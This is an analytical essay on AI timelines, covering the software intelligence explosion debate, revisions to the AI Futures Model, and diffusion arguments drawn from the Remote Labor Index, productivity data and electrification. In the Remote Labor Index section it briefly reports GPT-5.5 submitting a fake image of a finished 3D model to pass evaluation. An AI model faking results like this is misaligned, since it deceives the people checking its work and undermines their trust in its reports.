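Estimating *r* requires the growth rates of software and research effort, both of which are hard to measure. Forethought collected evidence on software from several fields. The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. For the game of Go, it halved about every four months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated a halving time of eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. Forethought's estimate of six months is a compromise between Epoch's figure and a figure of about four months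 for the falling cost of running models. Epoch's figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, while the cost figure includes some savings unrelated to software.

Forethought used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort. It concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts *r* above 1.

That conclusion could easily change. Suppose cumulative effort doubled every nine months (an invented figure). Epoch's central estimate for language models then gives an *r* of 9/8, or about 1.1, but the two ends of its confidence interval give 0.6 and 1.8. The uncertainty in this one input therefore allows for either an intelligence explosion or progress that slows down. Efficiency figures also miss new abilities, which Forethought thinks may matter more than efficiency, so they may make *r* look too low. But companies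 were also adding chips for experiments throughout this period, and an estimate that credits all the progress to researchers makes *r* look too high.

Estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models have put substantial probability on values above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* treats these estimates as suggestive, but argues that the data are weak, the models are misspecified, and targeted experiments are the best way forward. A critic of a related Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The critic worried that the formal presentation could make such guesses look like evidence. It seems that *r* could easily be above or below 1.

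#### Chips and training runs

The model also assumes that research needs only labour, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Greenblatt's model gives labour a 55% weight, so doubling the labour on a fixed stock of chips multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling of software quality then takes 1.08 times as long as the last, rather than 0.79 times as long, and ten doublings take about five years instead of 17 months. Progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

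Forethought's main answer is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, the same chips can run twice as many experiments after each doubling, which restores the 17-month figure. This answer works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but badly for ideas whose value shows only at the scale of the largest models, because companies will want to use any saved compute to make those models bigger.

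Training runs also cause delay, since each new generation of AI can take months to train. If every generation took three months, fewer than six would fit into the 17 months. Forethought again answers that efficiency gains can shorten the runs. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its own model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that the period from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) must last at least six months, to allow for unknown steps that can't be hurried.

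The stock of chips won't stay fixed, however, because companies are buying more every year and advanced AI could help design and manufacture them. Lifland and Halstead both adjusted their takeoff forecasts for this, and Halstead thinks it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. A software-only explosion is the fastest route to superintelligence, but a slower feedback loop that includes chip factories could still reach it well before 2046.

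The acceleration at Anthropic can't show whether the software-only loop works. If Tadepalli is right about the extra chips for experiments, the acceleration so far came from AI and more compute together. Cotra's essay on METR's findings is subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", but whether acceleration compounds is disputed.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

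The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed public model for turning these ideas into dates. It simulates progress at the leading AI company by tracking "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste, then improves itself until it becomes superintelligent or stalls. Each forecaster supplies a range of values for every uncertain quantity, and the simulation runs many times with values drawn from those ranges. The resulting spread of arrival dates is that forecaster's timeline, before any adjustment for things the model leaves out.

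One input to the model is how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The project originally estimated this from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

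A simple version of the uplift method rests on the assumption that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. The 1 is subtracted because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

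All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs to every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift values.

#### From April 2025 to August 2026

The team has moved its dates both later and sooner. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 in mid-2024, during work on *AI 2027*, and 2028 by publication in April 2025, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. The rest of the team's medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The dates then moved later during 2025 and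 sooner during 2026, as the medians for the Automated Coder show.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision was mostly a response to faster progress on METR's tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues had put the doubling time of the time horizon at 5.5 months; Kokotajlo cut this to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They were also impressed by the commercial success of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

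The team also grades *AI 2027* against actual events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in training compute and staff.

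#### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts far more than any earlier evidence had. Less than three months after the August forecasts, the whole team thought SAR, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. That speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive.

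| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
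| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's findings about Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those sources would shift several of the dates together. Davidson's model assumes the feedback that is in dispute. Several of the simple extrapolations, however, leave out any further acceleration from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

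The team got the February date by keeping its August model and discarding the simulated histories that didn't match METR's estimate for November 2026. In the remaining histories, AI typically already has the research taste of a median human researcher, so SAR is close. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining histories had slower growth.

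Very few histories matched. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Filtering treats METR's estimate as correct, but METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were much smaller. Suppose someone starts at 4% and thinks a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 than if it is lower. After reading the report, they should put the chance at 29%, whereas the filter sets it to 100%. The forecasters had good reasons to start higher than their own model, which they never fully trusted, but the calculation shows how much the filter's assumption can affect the result.

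It is still unclear why the model's predictions were so far off. Lifland and colleagues tried changing both its inputs and its structure, and reached no strong conclusions. One possible cause is the data series behind the model, which the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August had not been updated since the previous December and might miss a burst of above-trend progress in 2026. The starting estimates of how much AI speeds up research may also have been too low. In August, Kokotajlo thought that AI made software engineers twice as fast, while Cotra calculated in November that Anthropic's researchers would need to be about ten times as fast to explain what METR found. If the true figure is closer to Kokotajlo's, the model was less wrong than the November update implies, and METR's estimate is too high.

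### Whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields

In the AI Futures Model, getting from SAR to TED-AI takes more of the same kind of research. Tadepalli objects that this step may have to wait for data from outside the AI companies, and that METR's report provides no evidence on whether it will. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but admits to not having thought about it enough to join the debate.

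Patel is the most prominent recent convert to the opposite view. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. (Patel calls this superintelligence, though it matches the definition of TED-AI.)

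Much of the change came from watching AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 a model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

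Patel expects this kind of problem-solving to matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them, whereas AI companies can use a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter without knowing why it works. Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers already had important pieces of it before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. A persistent AI that knows every neighbouring field might find many such combinations.

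This is a good argument that AI will automate AI research, but a much weaker one about other fields. Mathematics even provides a counterexample, since an AI can evidently be superhuman at it and still be incompetent at an ordinary job. Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as Patel's video editor.

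Patel argues that faster AI research would improve AI in other areas too, because learning algorithms are general. The inventors of the transformer wanted better machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding problems and became useful in many other areas. Patel says GPT-6 is still narrow but does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. If automated researchers made as much progress in a single year as separates those two models, the resulting AI would be far more capable in general, even if the researchers themselves were good only at AI research.

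There are two objections to this reasoning. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, argued that most of the work in making AGI lies in turning fuzzy goals into measures that AI can improve on without cheating. Patel answers that good general measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are reasonable tests of learning ability, but a high score wouldn't show that an AI gives sound advice on a company merger, where the outcome takes years to appear and people disagree about what caused it.

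The other objection concerns data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic examples. This work required no expertise in medicine or law, so automated AI researchers could presumably do it too.

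The study deals only with a kind of data that already exists in abundance, while Tadepalli's bottleneck is data that nobody has collected yet. Machine-learning researchers can filter the web themselves, but learning which patients recover on which treatment requires patients. Kokotajlo gave a better answer to this in the discussion that Patel hosted, where he expected the data inefficiency of current AI to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research accelerates. An AI that learned from experience as efficiently as a junior doctor would need far fewer cases than current models do, and many copies could learn at once. It is an open question whether automated researchers could find such a method, but finding it would be AI research, which is what they would be best at.

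Tadepalli's distinction is correct, but it supports long timelines less than it may seem to. Suppose someone thinks SAR has a 30% chance of arriving by 2028 and that, if it does, there is only a 20% chance of TED-AI within a year. The chance of TED-AI by that route is 6%. If they raise the first number to 60% because of METR's report and leave the second alone, that chance doubles to 12%. Evidence about AI research should therefore affect the TED-AI forecast of anyone who thinks progress in AI research might carry over to other fields. In this example, though, it can't raise the chance by that route above 20% unless they also learn something about how well that progress carries over.

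### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part ways

Kokotajlo and Erdil opened their discussion with these links. Asked why extreme superintelligence was unlikely soon, Erdil said the two differed mainly in how strongly they believed in the software-only explosion, which Erdil calls a "software-only singularity". Erdil described it as a loop in which AI makes ever better use of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. In this scenario, the loop runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and something like ten years of progress happens in six months.

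Fitting ten years of AI progress into six months would be demanding. At Forethought's pace of one doubling every six months, ten years of progress is 20 doublings. With *r* at 1.5, the first doubling would have to take a little over five weeks, nearly five times as fast as people have managed.

Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, arguing that the evidence didn't justify more. Kokotajlo gave it over 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected a large acceleration to follow, though he was somewhat unsure how large it would be.

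Those numbers nearly match the roughly 20% and more than 50% that the two gave for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The two time windows differ by about a year, but the comparison suggests that Erdil sees little chance of reaching that level so soon by any other route. If Erdil came to believe in the software-only explosion as strongly as Kokotajlo does, most of the gap between them would disappear. (Erdil's 10–20% also requires AI to automate the research in the first place, so some of the doubt may lie there.)

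Erdil still expects fast progress in the near term. For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that can beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are compatible with a median of 2040 for full automation, because progress can be fast at any value of *r* while chips, data and staff increase every year. Evidence about the disagreement has to come from inside the companies. Erdil's estimate of *r* should rise if a company's progress kept accelerating while its research compute stayed flat, and Kokotajlo's should fall if a company automated nearly all of its research and then sped up only as fast as it could buy chips.

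## How long the world takes to change once AI is capable

An AI company could build a machine in 2028 that outperforms every human expert, and hospitals, factories and governments could still look much the same in 2035. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suspects that many people who aren't particularly worried about extinction from AI expect AGI very soon but expect AI to transform the real world only after a very long time.

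The vagueness of "AGI" explains some of this. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines tend to forecast a milder kind of AGI, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Someone who uses the term for a system they expect in 2027, and who expects radical superintelligence in 2040, seems to predict a 13-year takeoff. If they reserved the term for a stronger system they expect in 2036, the same forecast would imply a four-year takeoff.

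### Years of progress per calendar year

To avoid relying on definitions, Cotra proposes measuring progress in physical technology. Over the past 20 years or so, scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robots and spacecraft at some average pace. One year at that pace counts as a year of progress. If AI becomes able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of those scientists and engineers, how many years of progress will these fields make in each calendar year?

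On the fast view, the number stays low for the months AI takes to improve its own software. It then shoots up, because the resulting AI can create in months, weeks or days technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating pace, but only once machines have taken over the physical work of producing AI as well, which presumably includes making chips. The number therefore starts to climb before AI can do all of science, and climbs for several years. On the third view, there is no takeoff. The number rises a little above one, or AI just keeps it at one when progress would otherwise have stagnated.

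Calling the middle view "slow" is misleading. If the yardstick were 3, 10, 30 and 100 in four successive years (invented numbers), physical technology would make 143 years of progress in those four years. A forecaster who expects a steady 1.2 would expect less than five years of progress over the same period. That forecaster and someone who holds the middle view might both give 2028 as the date for automated science, though Cotra points out that people who expect a slower takeoff usually expect that milestone later too.

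Cotra's yardstick measures discoveries and better processes, which can advance much faster than everyday life changes. Battery researchers could make ten years of progress in one while most cars on the road keep their old batteries. The case for slow effects is mostly about diffusion, the spread of technology into use. Cotra mentions an alternative yardstick, the size of the world economy, which would capture more of this spread.

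### From invention to institutional change

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of that case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect transformative effects to take decades, and call this their median outcome without giving probabilities. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They divide the path from a new method to a changed society into stages, each with its own speed limits. The table is based on a slide presentation by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

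| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps users | Unreliable models, and the last details that make a product usable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn new tools and habits |
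| Institutional adjustment | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

Stronger AI could do much of the work of invention, which is the premise of the software feedback loop, and of turning models into products. It could also shorten adoption, because people need less training to use a system that understands ordinary speech and can do a whole job by itself. Institutional adjustment is the hardest stage to shorten. An AI could draft a new hospital procedure in minutes, but doctors, insurers and regulators would still have to agree to it.

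Narayanan and Kapoor developed this point in a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Many of the limits on an AI system lie outside the system, so improving its design can't remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and nobody attributes this to a lack of skilled programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay, because earlier technologies had already made most of the possible gains in those parts. In competitive fields such as law, extra productivity can lead each side to do more work to keep up with the other. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

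Their view is hard to test with evidence about capabilities. They write that their slow timeline doesn't depend on capabilities hitting a wall, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change how sceptical anyone is of it. That is consistent, but only evidence about AI's effects can then count strongly against them, and such evidence arrives late. They do admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which is the one exception they allow.

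By November 2026, they were taking that possibility more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improving AI. They call AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. They criticise both people who treat superintelligence as able to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

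Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They go beyond the usual argument by asking how to make trials faster, perhaps by replacing some of the testing with computer simulation. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and eight to test. AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total from eleven years to eight, and a reform that also halved the testing time would cut it to four. On this account, how long AI takes to have an effect once it is capable depends partly on what governments and professions decide to do, and anyone who forecasts "decades" is assuming that they will reform slowly.

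Someone who holds the fast view would object that a sufficiently capable AI need not wait for existing institutions. It could run its own companies, laboratories and robots, and its products could replace the old ones without any hospital or factory reorganising. This seems right for goods that people can buy freely, but less so for medicines, aircraft or houses, which need official approval however well they are designed. Much of the disagreement about speed is over how much of the economy needs such approval, and whether regulators could enforce that requirement against an AI that could outcompete or overpower them.

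### Paid work and large software projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the best evidence on how close AI is to doing whole jobs. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

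| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models caused only part of the increase. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July update, the newer agents worked in pairs, with one playing a demanding client and sending work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals. These differences hardly matter for predicting adoption, because a real client could set up the same pair of agents and spend the same amount.

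These results complicate Kapoor and colleagues' claim of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The index includes work that no computer can mark, such as an architect's drawings, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. But each project comes with a complete brief, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to a client, being physically present, or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. The index's tasks are therefore more open-ended than a coding test but much less so than most jobs. When Kapoor's group had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

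An automation rate of 41% doesn't mean that clients will give 41% of such work to AI, because they don't know in advance which projects will succeed. Say an AI attempt costs $50 and a proper check costs $40. On a $200 project, the client always pays that $90, and 59% of the time also pays a freelancer $200 to redo the work. The average cost is $208, so using AI loses money. At a 50% success rate, it would save $10. Smooth progress in capability can therefore produce a sudden change in adoption, probably starting with the most expensive projects. With the same costs, an AI that succeeds 15% of the time is already worth trying on a $633 project, the index's average price.

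Checking may well cost more than $40. The July update also tested whether AI could replace the human evaluators, but the AI evaluator overrated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of the finished object, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

Staff at Epoch AI got similar results when they gave AI their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October averaged 65% on the marking scheme, so a manager would still have to find and supply what was missing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of those models, nor any of the four others in a later test, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

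Software gives the clearest cases of AI removing a traditional cause of delay. Organisations often keep outdated programs for decades because replacing them is expensive and risky. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team in support, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which makes the project roughly three to seven times as fast.

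These projects are also close to the best case for AI. The old program shows what the new one should do, so engineers can run both and compare the results. The company that owned the code could also decide to replace it without asking anyone else. A new air traffic control system would need the same kind of programming, but also new equipment and the agreement of airlines, unions and governments.

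### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Many more people have access to AI than use it heavily. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work completed in June, that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, divides firms into three groups, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He says most have not yet used AI at scale. Some have become less productive for now because they pay staff to experiment with AI and have gained little from it. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it well and have made large gains.

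Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating availability as diffusion. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. The barrier had looked like human habit, but it was mostly the need to choose a model from a menu, which a single product update could remove. Retraining a profession will take longer than that, but the example shows how easily one can mistake bad product design for a deep social limit.

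So far, AI has affected the American economy mainly through the money companies spend on building it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would have differed without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of this went on imports, which don't count towards American GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP for domestic producers, which is also Furman's estimate of the investment's overall effect on GDP. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

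Neither figure includes any benefit from using AI. Furman believes AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and also find AI's own effect small. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more negative. 冯 reports Mihov's calculation that total factor productivity (the part of output that extra workers and equipment can't explain) has fallen in 2026.

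None of these economists finds anything like a transformed economy, and Furman doesn't expect one. His best guess is that growth in output per hour will rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. After five years, that would make output per hour only 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, which people might barely notice among everything else that affects the economy. After 20 years, it would be 22% higher. Some people in Silicon Valley hope for growth of 10% a year, which would raise output per hour by more than 60% in five years and nearly sevenfold in 20.

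The 2026 figures are strong evidence about the past but much weaker evidence about the future. They mostly reflect models from 2025 and early 2026, before the best score on the Remote Labor Index reached 20%. If firms were still learning to use those models, some of the benefits would arrive later even without better AI. Furman thinks so, and says that people use only a small part of what existing models can do. Carollo and colleagues also expect most of the transition to lie ahead. The data can't rule out a rapid change in 2028, but they show that about four years of very fast AI progress after the release of ChatGPT did not produce one.

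### The comparison with electricity

People who expect AI's effects to be slow often compare it with the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan developed practical light bulbs around 1879, and power stations opened in New York and London soon afterwards. Yet *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), drawing on the work of the economist Paul David, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1900. Their share passed half only around 1919. An equally long delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would end in the early 2060s.

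Much of the delay came from old factories that still worked. A steam engine drove machines through heavy shafts and belts that ran through the whole building, and replacing them before they wore out wasn't worth the money. At first, owners added electric motors to the existing shafts, which saved a little energy. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Builders could then put up light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find that American manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

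Most firms today seem to be fitting AI into their existing ways of working, much as early factories attached electric motors to the shafts built for steam engines. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same departments, meetings and approvals may save each person an hour a week, but reorganising the work would bring larger gains. History also shows that diffusion need not be gradual. After three decades of disappointing productivity figures, an economist who looked only at those figures in 1915 could easily have missed the surge a few years away. Weak figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with either a long wait or a short one.

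Several causes of the delay had little to do with motors or factory design. Electricity had to become cheap, which required large power stations and new regulation that freed utilities from town governments' control. David and Wright also give weight to the end of mass immigration from Europe. Real hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to make better use of each worker. Economies therefore don't take a fixed 40 years or so to reorganise, and the conditions that favour AI could arrive much sooner or much later.

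Supply is clearly less of an obstacle for AI than it was for electricity. A factory needed a power line before it could use an electric motor, but anyone with an internet connection can use a new model on the day of its release. The data centres that run these models require huge investment, which investors are already providing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the American buildout would cost an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than electrification took.

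The comparison with electrification is weakest where it depends on a shortage of expertise. David observed that factories couldn't change widely until enough architects and engineers had learned the new approach by working out its details in many kinds of plant. A dynamo couldn't help with that work, but an AI that could redesign one insurance company's claims department could do the same for a thousand others at once, and what it learned from the first could improve its work on the rest. Top-expert-dominating AI could do this kind of reorganising, and the years it took to train people for electrification could shrink to months.

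However, expertise would not have persuaded a factory owner in 1905 to scrap a profitable steam-powered plant. Even a perfect design for a new factory would have changed the owner's mind only if it made the factory much cheaper to build or run. AI might bring such savings to offices, which run mostly on software and routine, and the Bun and GitHub projects suggest that the cost of replacing software is already falling quickly. Power grids, hospitals and housing will take longer to change because their equipment is physical and lasts for decades. A new competitor has no old equipment and can start with the new design, so the speed of change will also depend on how easily such firms can enter a market and how long the old ones can survive.

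## When two decades counts as a long time

In 2016, even a 10% chance of advanced AI within twenty years sounded bold enough to need a long defence. Now a forecast that puts it twenty years away sounds cautious, even before adding years for the technology to spread.

### From a bold forecast to a cautious one

Holden Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10% figure, but highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%.

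The evidence was thin. A 2014 survey of AI researchers implied at least a 10% chance within the period, but Karnofsky suspected that most of them had answered without much thought, and he found trend extrapolation little help. He relied more on detailed conversations with three junior researchers. One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Forethought reports that in January 2025 he thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

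In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, shows how far the debate has moved by noting that Karnofsky's post took 8,500 words to justify that 10%. Before ChatGPT, she writes, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years away. They wanted work on safety, security and international agreement to begin at once, because it could take decades. People with "long timelines" saw no sign of such AI in the next 30 years and thought the work premature. By 2025 many of the second group were forecasting human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. The work hasn't become any quicker, so by the original argument, expecting such AI in twenty years is still a reason to start now.

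The change is larger than it sounds, because Karnofsky was defending a 10% chance, while people who say "twenty years" today usually mean a median. Suppose someone in December 2026 has a median of 20 years and thinks that, if AI hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving is the same every year. That yearly chance, or hazard rate, is about 3.4%, which gives a 29% chance of arrival by the end of 2036. So a forecaster who now counts as cautious may give Karnofsky's date nearly three times the probability he defended.

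Most of the movement in forecasts came after 2020. Cotra's forecast that year put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at only a little over 10%. *Where AI forecasting stands today* reports that it put the chance at about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the typical estimate in 2020 was that AGI was about 50 years away. Within five years, that had fallen to about five years.

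Metaculus forecasts have since moved slightly later. In February 2026, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than in the forecasts from a year earlier. *Shrinking AGI timelines* also criticises Metaculus's definition of AGI, but a flawed definition can't easily explain why the wait shrank by 45 years, unless users changed their minds about what it meant.

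This shift happened mainly among people who follow AI closely. One reader of Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who were asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader thought the physicists might not know the latest AI, or that people in technology might underestimate physics. Erdil similarly wrote in 2025 that a median of about 20 years for automating all remote work would strike most of the world as aggressive, but that many people in the field treated one to ten years as the default and expected anyone who disagreed to explain why.

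### Whether twenty years is a convenient answer

People have long suspected that forecasters choose twenty years because it suits them. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is close enough to attract attention and far enough away to leave room for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It is also about as long as a typical forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. Bostrom observes that people in the 1940s often expected intelligent machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date had since moved back by a year every year.

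Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the suspicion that people tend to predict human-level AI about two decades away. They used 95 dated predictions, the earliest from 1950. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for that distance. They found no support for the related "Maes-Garreau law", that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

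Another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread a column headed "expert authority". The column recorded whether a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, not whether an expert had made it, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' fields.

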